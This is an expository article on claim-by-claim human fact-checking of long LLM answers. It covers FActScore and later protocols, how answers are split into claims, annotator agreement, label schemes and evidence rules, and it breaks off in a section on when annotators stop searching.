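# Checking Long AI Answers Claim by Claim: Annotation Protocols, Rater Reliability and Cost

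## How people check a long answer claim by claim

Claim-level fact-checking measures the factual accuracy of long answers from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human annotators split a response into claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be checked separately. They then compare each claim with a knowledge source that serves as the standard of accuracy, such as Wikipedia or a list of approved websites. The share of claims that the source supports is the response's factual precision.

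Researchers use the labels to score and compare models and to test automatic checkers. These checkers are programs that do the same work without people, and most of them run on language models. Much of the current practice goes back to *FACTSCORE* (2023), in which Min, Krishna and colleagues defined a score of that name and paid freelancers to label biographies written by three commercial models.

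### Why one label per response is too coarse

In that study, an average ChatGPT biography had about 155 words and 35 claims, some right and some wrong. A single true-or-false label for the whole text loses most of this information. Min and colleagues give the example of two responses, one with two thirds of its claims supported and the other with a tenth. Both score zero if every claim must be supported.

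Checking an answer sentence by sentence helps less than one might expect. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported information. Some earlier evaluators added a label for partial support to handle mixed sentences, but Min and colleagues thought it too subjective for annotators to apply consistently. Others failed any sentence that contained an error, so one wrong date counted as much as a wholly invented career. The main reason for splitting sentences into claims is that a claim with one piece of information can rarely be half right.

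Min and colleagues also asked annotators to judge only whether a stated knowledge source supported each claim, rather than whether the claim was true in general, because sources conflict and users differ in which ones they trust. The choice of source can change the score considerably. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic checker on biographies from several versions of one model, first with web search results as evidence and then with the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision fell by about twenty points for the versions that wrote at length, and the article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. Part of that gap may come from the checker missing the right passage. Min and colleagues found a smaller gap when they searched the whole web by hand for 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known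 people that their source had not supported, and found support for three.

### The pipeline of 2023

Min and colleagues selected 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They sampled evenly across categories of rarity and nationality so that obscure people counted as much as famous ones. They then gave three models the same request for a biography of each person. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from what they had learned in training, while PerplexityAI also searched the web. The researchers used a set of rules to remove responses in which the model declined to answer. All three systems are long out of date, so their scores are of historical interest only.

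A program split each response into sentences, and InstructGPT, given worked examples, broke each sentence into independent factual claims. Annotators then revised these claims, splitting 18% and merging 34%.

A second group of annotators, freelancers who had named fact-checking as their expertise, did the labelling. They worked through the text sentence by sentence with Wikipedia open beside it, and they were free to follow links and search beyond the subject's own page. Each claim received one of three labels:

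- *Supported*, if text in the English Wikipedia showed the claim to be definitely correct.
- *Not-supported*, if Wikipedia contradicted the claim or held no evidence for it.
- *Irrelevant*, if the claim had nothing to do with the request, or no longer had once an annotator had corrected an earlier error.

For a supported claim, the annotator also clicked the Wikipedia sentence that backed it. If any claim in a sentence of the biography had one of the other two labels, the annotator rewrote that sentence to make it accurate. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data, and their labels matched on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model.

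A Not-supported label does not necessarily mean that a claim is false. The label applies both when a biography places an actor in the wrong film and when it mentions a charitable donation that is not in Wikipedia.

### From labels to a score

Let $y$ be a response, $A_y$ the list of claims in it, and $C$ the knowledge source. The precision of one response is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

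where $|A_y|$ is the number of claims in the list. The FActScore of a model is the average of $f(y)$ over all prompts to which the model gave a response. Refusals drop out of the average altogether.

A single sentence can contain many claims. For example, one sentence in the data says that the singer and actress Ylona Garcia has appeared in several television shows and names three of them. The annotated list for that sentence contains eight claims.

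| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has appeared in various TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia appeared in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | Supported |
| Garcia appeared in *Wansapanataym* | Not-supported |
| *Wansapanataym* is a television show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia appeared in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not-supported |
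| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | Irrelevant |

*Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show, but without support for Garcia's part in it, that fact doesn't belong in her biography, whereas the same kind of statement about *ASAP* counts in the model's favour.

Four of the sentence's eight claims are supported, so it scores 4/8, or 50%. Without the two irrelevant claims, it would score 4/6, or 67%. The formula does not mention irrelevant claims, but the published figures show that they stay in the denominator. For InstructGPT, 42.3% of the labels were Supported, 43.2% Not-supported and 14.0% Irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. Dividing 42.3 by the sum of all three gives 42.5%, the score that Min and colleagues report. An unsupported credit therefore lowers the model's score twice when the next claim depends on it.

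The convention matters most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results about someone else. When asked about a John Estes, for example, it described an actor called William Estes, and annotators marked all four claims in the sentence Irrelevant. PerplexityAI's published score is 71.5%, but it would be roughly 85% if irrelevant claims were left out of the denominator.

Not all later automatic checkers follow this rule. VeriScore, a 2024 checker, credits any claim that web evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues stopped crediting irrelevant claims, precision for the versions of the model that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of requests. These drops are upper limits, because the model used to judge relevance also rejected many claims that human annotators considered relevant.

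Precision doesn't measure what a response leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommended publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims beside the score. Newer work often adds a measure of recall. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses the same precision ratio and pairs it with a recall of $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is a target number that the researcher sets. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. Recall is needed because a model can rank first on precision while saying very little. Amatya and colleagues tested one model whose training had pushed it towards one-word answers, and its biographies averaged 0.6 claims. It had the highest precision of the six models compared, 37.4%, but a recall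 of 1.9% with $K$ at 20.

### Three assumptions behind the number

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim in a response counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the combination meets these conditions reasonably well, and they advise against using the score for nuanced or open-ended subjects.

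The first assumption does not always hold, even for biographies. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective, including praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that the system had copied from a journalist. An encyclopedia cannot settle subjective questions such as whether an achievement was heroic.

Equal weighting has drawn more criticism. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a response that says the solar system has nine planets and then describes the planets accurately. It still earns a high precision because the wrong number is one claim among many. To measure the effect, they collected model responses to 6,733 questions and had a model remove or falsify the most important information in each. FActScore fell by only about 5% to 7% when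 the key information was wrong, and hardly at all when it was missing. The formula predicts such small changes because the unaltered responses to questions with a single correct answer averaged 22 claims, so one error moves the score by less than five points.

Wanner and colleagues had a model decide which claims were vital. A Japanese study using human annotators found a similar pattern. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked three professionals to label 1,913 claims for importance as well as accuracy, and only 25% of the claims answered the question directly. An unweighted score for such responses mostly reflects the supplementary claims. Wanner and colleagues propose either computing precision over the vital claims alone or flagging a response if any vital claim lacks support. The second option again gives the whole response a single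 label, but an error in a minor detail, such as a middle name, no longer triggers the flag.

The third assumption sometimes fails because Wikipedia contradicts itself. One of the 30 PerplexityAI errors concerned a film producer for whom Wikipedia listed one award for a film in a table and several in the running text. Two careful annotators can give the same claim opposite labels if one finds the table and the other finds the text. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents a dataset of such contradictions from the English edition.

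### Using the labels to test automatic checkers

Having people label responses cost $4 each, too much to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues built automatic checkers. They compared these with the human labels on both single claims and the overall score. On InstructGPT's biographies, a checker that used ChatGPT with passages retrieved from Wikipedia did better on single claims. Its F1 (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) was 87.5, against 83.2 for a checker that combined a small open model with a second statistical test. But most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it put the overall score at 47.6%, compared with the annotators' 42.5%. The smaller checker made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out, and its overall score was 41.1%. Labels on individual claims are needed to detect such offsetting errors,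 because the overall score can still be nearly correct.

Recent tests use the same design with newer checkers. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims. Where the two annotators had agreed with each other, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so its precision figures are probably too low.

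Small tests can also leave open whether the labels are correct. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students relabelled 200 claims from the FActScore data to validate gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as a judge. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. This is decent evidence that the model behaves like a third annotator, but no evidence that any of the three was right.

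### From biographies to research reports

Since 2023, the task has expanded to cover a wider range of questions, more sources of evidence and longer texts. Niwa and colleagues started from 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, on subjects from medicine to nuclear energy, and collected 170 responses from eleven models. Their annotators used web pages from 1,397 approved domains instead of one encyclopedia. The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, so the team recorded a date on which each label holds. They then used the labels to test six models as checkers. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, by 3.6 to 12.4 points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

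*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, the long, cited research reports that search-based AI systems write in answer to specialist questions. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to resolve, so the team sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. Annotators checked these claims against the wider scientific literature, since a cited paper may be outdated or disputed. They labelled whole sentences, and a sentence failed if any part of it did. Min and colleagues had rejected this strict rule, but Huang and colleagues returned to it to avoid the errors that arise when a model splits technical sentences into claims.

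Automatic checkers that follow the earlier approach did poorly on this material. In a test on 621 claims, with every checker running on the same underlying model, VeriScore agreed with the final labels on 52.5% of claims and SAFE, another checker from 2024, on 55.9%. Huang and colleagues' own checker, which processes whole documents and runs follow-up queries on them, agreed on 83.4%. These figures may somewhat overstate its lead, because the experts had revised their labels after reading its verdicts and reasons.

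## Splitting an answer into claims

Precision is the share of listed claims that are supported, so it depends partly on how the answer is split into claims. Two teams can label every claim correctly and still report different precision for the same answer because one team split it more finely. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four automatic extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same language model for each method. VeriScore's method extracted 7,420 claims, and DnD extracted 27,717. The gap comes partly from how finely each method splits answers and partly from how much it skips as uncheckable.

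### One sentence, five steps

Most protocols go through the same steps, though not always in the same order. Suppose that a response about a nurse named Anna Berg (an invented person, with an invented life) contains this passage:

> Anna Berg trained as a nurse in Oslo. She opened a free clinic there in 1962 and closed it three years later because the city withdrew its grant, a sadly short-sighted decision.

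The annotator first splits the answer into sentences. That is easy here, but lists need more care. Metropolitansky and Larson split at line breaks before looking for full stops, because bullet points often have no punctuation and a whole list would otherwise count as one sentence. A bullet point can also lose its meaning without the line that introduces it. For example, "Investing in renewable energy sources" might be advice or a description of something a company has done.

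Splitting conversations by sentence can make checking less accurate. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) extracted claims from each turn as a whole in *VISTA*, their method for checking dialogue. When they restored sentence splitting in their version of FActScore's automatic checker, its accuracy on two datasets fell by 4% to 12%.

The second step is to split. The second sentence about Berg breaks into four fragments:

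- She opened a free clinic there in 1962.
- She closed it three years later.
- The city withdrew its grant.
- The decision was sadly short-sighted.

These fragments can't be checked on their own, so the third step is decontextualisation, rewriting each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) points out that this restores some of the words that splitting removed. "She" becomes Anna Berg, "there" becomes Oslo and "it" becomes her free clinic. Protocols differ in how much surrounding text the editor may use. VeriScore's method uses up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators could resolve pronouns only from earlier text, to keep later information out of the claim.

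The fourth step restores time and cause. "Three years later" is unclear without the opening date, so the annotator replaces it with 1965. Splitting also removed the word "because", which joined two fragments, so the annotator adds a claim that states the causal link.

Finally, the annotator drops what no source could settle. The last fragment is an opinion, whether the decision in question was Berg's or the city's. Four claims remain:

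1. Anna Berg opened a free clinic in Oslo in 1962.
2. Anna Berg closed her free clinic in Oslo in 1965.
3. The city of Oslo withdrew its grant to Anna Berg's free clinic.
4. Anna Berg closed her free clinic in Oslo because the city withdrew its grant.

Suppose the knowledge source confirms all the dates but shows that Berg closed the clinic because she was ill, and that the city had withdrawn its grant a year earlier, in 1964. The response contains one mistake, about the reason for the closure, but its score depends on how it is split into claims.

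| Split | Claims | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four claims above | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Too coarse: everything except the opinion in one claim | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Too fine: ten claims | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Cause lost: only the first three claims | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Meaning changed: claim 3 now reads "withdrew its grant in 1965" | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The ten-claim version lists separately that Berg opened a clinic, that it was free, that it was in Oslo, that it opened in 1962, that she closed it, that she did so in 1965, that it had a grant, that the grant came from the city, that the city withdrew it, and that this was why she closed the clinic. Nine of these claims are easy facts, and one is an error. In the last row, the annotator has attached the date of the closure to the withdrawal of the grant. The response never said when the city withdrew the grant, so the annotator introduced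 the second error.

Automatic methods make this kind of mistake at very different rates. Metropolitansky and Larson used a language model to judge whether the original text implied each extracted claim. The model judged that the text implied 99.2% of VeriScore's claims and 99.0% of those from Claimify, their own method, but only 89.1% of DnD's. The model was reasonably reliable, disagreeing with the researchers' own labels on five of 80 claims.

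### What gets lost between the claims

Automatically extracted claims commonly lack a condition that was in the original answer. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had drawn from answers to real users' questions, and found 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous name or term, and 6% made a comparison with one side missing. In one of the paper's examples, according to one response, the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim omitted the condition about demand.

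Each response also had an average of 1.24 missing claims, compared with 24.5 extracted. The missing claims were links of time or cause, like the "because" in the sentence about Berg. To find them, Liu and colleagues used a program that matched the words of the response against those of the claims, and showed annotators the text that no claim had covered. An editor could get much the same result by hand, crossing out each part of the response once a claim contains it.

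Even complete claims can mislead when people share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a machine-written biography of Dick Hanley that combined a swimmer's birth date with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so its precision is 100%, although the person it describes never existed. To catch such errors, they group the claims before checking them. Annotators decide how many people a reader without outside knowledge would think the text is about, then check all the claims about each person against a single Wikipedia page. For two open models of the time, this gave scores 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose names that several people share, so the effect on ordinary biographies is probably smaller.

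It is hard to say how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson argue that annotators cannot apply a standard such as "sufficiently self-contained" consistently. They give the example of a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" reads well on its own, but a fact-checker who found that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare might mark it false, which would misjudge the original sentence. Conversely, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete but can only refer to one court.

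They therefore propose testing whether the missing context changes the verdict. The tester writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on each version, and compares the two verdicts. In their experiment, the verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Some of these differences may be noise, because an automatic checker gave the verdicts and the two versions often led to different search results. Even so, missing context seems to matter about as often as Liu and colleagues' annotators thought.

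An editor who adds context to a claim may guess wrong. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets so that readers can see what the response did not say outright. In the pilot for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, annotators could switch between the bare claim and the expanded one while they looked for evidence. Both methods take little effort and let the person labeling a claim catch mistakes made by the person or program that wrote it.

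### Which statements to leave out

Min and colleagues' extraction method turns everything in a response into claims, which works for biographies because they consist mostly of checkable statements. Other responses mix facts with advice, speculation and opinion. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. This method extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies written by GPT-4 and 0.03 per sentence from its short stories.

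Human annotators need more detailed rules than this definition. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators go through 6,490 sentences from the Copilot answers and mark those that contained at least one verifiable claim. A statement qualified if it was specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. Advice, opinions, predictions and broad generalities did not qualify, and sentences that only introduced a list usually didn't either. The annotators had to ignore whether a statement was true, cited or relevant to the question. A sentence that was only partly factual still counted. For example, a sentence saying that a partnership between two companies illustrates the power of innovation counted because it asserts that the partnership exists.

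The annotators practised this yes-or-no decision in two rounds of nine answers each, discussing their disagreements after each round. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the main study. It reached 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident, so most of the remaining disagreement was over cases they recognised as borderline. One of the paper's authors was among the annotators and settled the disputes in the main study, so the final labels on these borderline sentences depend heavily on one person's judgment.

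A strict filter removes facts along with opinions. Metropolitansky and Larson estimate that VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the checkable pieces of information in the answers. DnD's covered 92%, but they also included about 80% of the uncheckable pieces. Claimify came closest to a balance, with 88% of the checkable pieces and 11% of the uncheckable ones, though the test reflects the Claimify designers' own view of what a good list contains. Claimify also discards any sentence that readers would probably interpret in different ways, even if part of it is clear.

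Uncheckable claims can survive a filter too. The procedure that Niwa and colleagues used for their Japanese benchmark ends with a model checking each claim for verifiability. The human annotators nevertheless marked 9% of the claims as impossible to evaluate, a label that normally stood only if all three chose it. These claims fell into four types:

- vague comparisons, such as a "large" scholarship budget with no standard of comparison (with the amount stated, the claim becomes checkable)
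- statements about what would follow if something were true
- remarks by the model about itself, such as a refusal to give details
- judgments about what people or governments should do

The team also removed 20 claims that the annotators could not make sense of and 19 duplicates.

The choice between dropping these statements and labeling them separately is partly about scoring. If the opinion about the clinic stayed on Berg's list and counted as unsupported, her biography would score three out of five, or 60%, instead of 75%. Lewis and colleagues kept such statements but labeled them "out of scope". In their human evaluation, 227 of the 888 claims received this label. Readers can then see how much of a response the check did not cover.

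A claim can be checkable but irrelevant to the user's question, so relevance needs a separate judgment. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, removed claims that neither helped to answer the question nor gave context for the answer, as well as claims that repeated others from the same sentence. Irrelevant claims lower a FActScore, but this rule removes them before scoring, so a response is not penalized for padding.

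### Three sizes of claim

FActScore uses the smallest unit, but "one piece of information" has no natural lower limit. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a statement that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It contains two claims, one per state, but an editor could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Song and colleagues' annotators objected to similar behaviour in SAFE, which drew four claims from one description of Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The response therefore gains or loses credit several times depending on whether the house is a museum.

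Some statements cannot be split this finely. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear cases of serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. The mention of a precedent and the description of what it was make sense only together.

Fully split claims are at least simple to judge, but the list gets long. PerplexityAI's biographies averaged 41 claims in about ten sentences.

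Context-completed claims are a compromise. Niwa and colleagues describe a five-step procedure taken from *VeriFact*, by Liu and colleagues: split each sentence, resolve pronouns and partial names, restore lost relations of time, cause and comparison, add presuppositions and other context, and revise the claim until someone could check it objectively. *VeriFact* makes the repairs after SAFE's extraction, in a stage of detection and rewriting. For the Japanese benchmark, a small model from Meta carried out all five steps, producing an average of 11.3 claims per response, and people only labelled the claims.

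With the added context, the annotator knows what to search for. However, a wrong date or condition now makes a claim false even if its core is true. Scores will therefore tend to be lower than for claims without context, but they more closely reflect the claims made in the response.

Preparing such claims takes annotators time, even when a model drafts them first. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution*, two annotators refined claims drafted by a Gemini model, resolving references and splitting steps of reasoning. They needed 35.7 seconds per sentence, plus 48.2 seconds to agree on a common version.

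In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues labelled whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims, so future checkers that split text differently can still use the labels. But this leaves the interpretation to annotators, who need the whole report to know what a sentence refers to and have to check every part of the sentence before accepting it.

Failing a whole sentence for one bad part also lowers scores considerably. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a model split sentences from two collections of summaries into an average of 4.7 and 5.0 claims each. If 95% of claims were supported and errors fell at random, only about 77% of five-claim sentences would pass (0.95 to the fifth power). Real errors tend to cluster, which would make the drop smaller, but sentence-level and claim-level scores are still not comparable. *Averaging Bias* also warns that a sentence label may hide an error in one part,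 which can happen if a reader judges the sentence by its overall impression.

Fully split claims suit biographies and other texts made of separate facts. Context-completed claims are better for explanations, because full splitting removes the conditions and causes that make up much of their content. The case for whole sentences is strongest in specialist reports, because an editor who doesn't know the field may be unable to split a technical sentence without changing its meaning.

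### How well people agree on the list

Min and colleagues' annotators merged InstructGPT's claims about twice as often as they split them (34% against 18%), so they found the claims too finely divided more often than too coarsely. These figures measure how much people edited one model's list, not how far two people agree, and starting from a list may have discouraged changes.

Several later studies asked people to rate finished lists. In Jung and colleagues' study, two medical doctors judged whether extracted claims were faithful and complete, and whether each sentence's list covered everything without repetition. Both doctors rated only 20 of the sentences, a small sample for establishing reliability. On those, Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, ranged from 0.597 to 0.955 depending on the question. Across all 200 sentences and 469 claims, the doctors rated 96.4% of the claims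 faithful and 96.0% complete. They found that the lists covered the whole content of 98.0% of sentences but avoided repetition in only 90.5%. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators rated claims from 429 sentences on five qualities without knowing which method had produced them. All three gave the same rating in 74% to 93% of cases, with Fleiss' kappa (also chance-corrected) between 0.5 and 0.88.

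Song and colleagues had three people choose between VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for the same text. All three made the same choice in 99 of 120 comparisons, and only 26 of the 360 individual judgments favoured SAFE. The instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and cost. The result is good evidence that people can recognise uncheckable claims, but weaker evidence about which list is better overall. The comparison did not test whether the three raters would have written similar lists themselves.

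A few studies have compared the lists of claims that people produced. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), annotators reached 92% agreement on how to split statements about health. The study did not correct this figure for chance, because the usual corrections require a count of the items that both annotators rejected, and there is no way to count the claims that neither annotator wrote.

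Annotators can also agree on how many claims a sentence contains but disagree about what those claims are. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators broke claims from scientific papers into a subject, an object and a predicate that states how the two are related. They found the same number of claims in 93% of the sentences they shared, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.64 for the subjects, 0.65 for the objects and 0.46 for the predicates.

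Lewis and colleagues measured agreement on the list of claims separately from agreement on the labels. Three linguistics students received claims that a model had extracted from 227 conversational turns, and they could add, edit or delete claims before labelling them. The average overlap between two students' lists (shared claims divided by all distinct claims) was 0.75. The corresponding F1 (twice the shared claims divided by the combined length of the two lists) was 0.86. For the labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832, but the researchers could calculate it only over claims that matched in wording or were nearly identical in meaning, because a claim that only one student had listed had no second label to compare.

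If one annotator writes all four claims about Anna Berg in the clinic example and another omits the causal one, they share three of four distinct claims. This gives an overlap of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86, the same as the students' averages. They label the three shared claims identically, so their label agreement is perfect. Yet the response has a precision of 75% on the first annotator's list and 100% on the second's.

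When all annotators receive the same finished list of claims, they cannot disagree about how to split the response. Min and colleagues' agreement rates come from pairs of people who labelled identical lists, as do the labels in Niwa and colleagues' benchmark. These figures therefore measure how reliably people judge a given claim. To measure how reliable the whole score is, a study would have to have at least two people split and label the same response, then report how much their lists overlap and how much their final scores differ. When annotators label whole sentences, they share a list by design, but any difference in how they read a sentence shows up as a difference in its label.

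## Labels, evidence rules and written instructions

Annotators working from the same finished list of claims can still label a claim differently. One may consult another page, accept an inference that a colleague would reject, or stop searching sooner. A written guideline has to settle these choices in advance. Niwa and colleagues published their guideline in October 2026 with their Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench.

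### The labels

Three annotators gave each claim one of five labels for accuracy:

- *Supported*, if the evidence showed the claim to be correct.
- *Refuted*, if the evidence showed it to be incorrect.
- *NotEnoughInfo*, if the claim stated a fact that the available pages did not settle, such as the minute at which the baseball player Shohei Ohtani was born.
- *Unevaluable*, if nothing could settle the claim even in principle, as with an opinion.
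- *Unclear*, if bad splitting or grammar had made the claim unreadable. Before using this label, annotators had to try to fill in missing words from the question and response.

They also labelled each claim's importance as Main, Sub or Irrelevant. A claim was Main if it would stand as an answer when shown on its own, even a wrong or partial one. For the question "What is the capital of Japan?", "It is Tokyo" and "I do not know" are both Main. "It became the capital in 1869" is Sub, because it is on topic but doesn't give the name the user asked for. A remark about Osaka's food culture is Irrelevant. FActScore uses Irrelevant in place of a verdict on accuracy. Here the two are separate, so an Irrelevant claim could also be Supported, as 54 of the 180 were.

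In the final data, 929 claims were Supported, 250 Refuted, 559 NotEnoughInfo and 175 Unevaluable. The models' precision depends heavily on how a researcher counts the NotEnoughInfo claims. It is 79% when only Supported and Refuted claims are counted, and 53% when NotEnoughInfo claims also count against the models.

Min and colleagues used one label, Not-supported, for claims that Niwa and colleagues would label either Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. They examined 30 of their Not-supported claims from PerplexityAI. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another seven, they rejected the claim after reading a whole page, often because the page lacked something it should have contained if the claim were true. For example, one biography said that Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention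 her.

Huang and colleagues labelled whole sentences in research reports as Supported, Inconclusive or Contradictory, and used a fourth label, None, for sentences with nothing to verify, such as headings, research questions and plans for future work. A sentence was Contradictory if any part of it was contradicted, and Inconclusive if no part was contradicted but at least one was unsettled. The Contradictory label therefore does not record where the error is or how much of the rest of the sentence is right. Niwa and colleagues kept this information by having annotators mark the smallest part of a Refuted claim that would have to change for the claim to be true.

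Huang and colleagues merged Inconclusive and Contradictory into a single Unsupported label when they scored automatic checkers. Collecting the finer labels is still useful, because researchers can merge labels later but would have to check the claims again to split them.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports good agreement on a label for partial support, which Min and colleagues had rejected as too subjective. Two annotators read 70 clinical claims, each paired with a quotation that a model had offered in support, and marked each claim as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 91.4% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected measure) of 0.853. At least one annotator chose partial support for 30 pairs, and both did for 25 of these. The task was easier than checking a biography because the annotators had one quotation to read for each claim and didn't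 have to search for evidence.

### Sources and dates

The 1,397 web domains that Niwa and colleagues approved fall into four groups, all of which some outside institution had already vetted:

- addresses that Japan's domain registry issues only to verified bodies, including government offices, universities and companies
- 73 media organisations listed by the national newspaper association
- 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange
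- 322 domains that appeared at least twice as references in Japanese Wikipedia articles on politics, incidents, disasters and elections

The team added the last two groups after a pilot in which three annotators checked 219 responses and needed sources that the first two groups did not cover. It excluded blogs, because their authorship is often unclear, and two fact-checking sites, because their articles might reveal the verdict to the automatic checkers that the benchmark tests. Excluding the fact-checking sites may have kept the annotators from using some of the most direct evidence, since the questions came from misleading posts of the kind that fact-checkers write about.

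A list of approved domains makes the choice of sources reproducible, but it does not make every page on those domains reliable. A company's page about its own product counts as evidence, for example. Of the 667 pages annotators cited, 205 came from central government and 172 from sites with Japan's company suffix.

Min and colleagues used a simpler rule, under which only Wikipedia counted as evidence and annotators could not rely on their own knowledge. Huang and colleagues let annotators use the wider literature, but a sentence could be labeled Supported only if no equally or more credible source contradicted it. Their rule requires annotators who can judge how credible a source is, and two specialists may disagree.

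A guideline also has to specify the date for which a label holds. Niwa and colleagues used the day they collected the evidence, unless the claim included a time. Answers to 21 of the 85 questions could change within a year, and answers to another 18 over a longer period. Several of the models that wrote the responses date from 2023 and 2024, while the published example labels are dated February 2026. A Refuted label can therefore mean that a claim has gone out of date since the model was trained.

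Even setting a date for the evidence doesn't settle which newer findings apply to a claim. Huang and colleagues re-examined a claim from SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims, that ADHD drugs do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset marks the claim as supported, in line with research from 2011. Newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, a broader outcome than the acute events in the original research. An annotator working today would have to decide whether these studies contradict the claim or address a different one.

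### How much inference to allow

Sources often support a claim only indirectly. Min and colleagues allowed annotators to combine two sentences, for example to work out someone's age at death from the dates of birth and death. Min and colleagues were also lenient about loose wording. A response could call a film an actor's breakthrough if it was one of the important films in that career, unless others were clearly more important. But they were strict about half-truths. The statement that Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton divorced was Not-supported unless the biography went on to mention that they later remarried each other.

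Some of their rules make a claim's label depend on the sentence it came from. For example, one response says that someone won a Grammy in 2013, when the award he won that year was an Academy Award. The list of claims includes both that he won a Grammy and that he won a Grammy in 2013. Annotators had to mark the first as Not-supported and the second as Supported, because the second adds only the year, which is right. This avoids penalising one error twice, but anyone who later reads the second claim on its own will think the label is wrong.

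Annotators with written rules still disagreed about some claims. Min and colleagues sorted these disagreements and found that 16% concerned facts that were highly likely given the source but not stated in it. Another 11% depended on how strictly the annotator read the claim, and 21% were plain mistakes. One disputed claim was that the cricketer Jack Leach made his Test debut in March 2018. According to Wikipedia, England called him up on 16 March and he first played in the second Test in Christchurch, but the page did not include the date of that match.

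Huang and colleagues required inferences to be transparent and logically valid, and evidence to guarantee the claim as stated. Under that rule, the claim about Leach's debut would need another source for the date of the match. Niwa and colleagues' annotators recorded one page and one passage per claim and could not use pages linked from that page. They could label the Leach claim Supported only if a single page contained enough to establish the month.

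### When to stop, and what silence means

For each claim in JSFactCheckBench, a model wrote one search query, and the team kept up to ten of the top 30 results that came from approved domains. The team left out PDFs because annotators would have spent too long reading documents dozens of pages long. All three annotators received the same pages in the same order and stopped as soon as they could decide.

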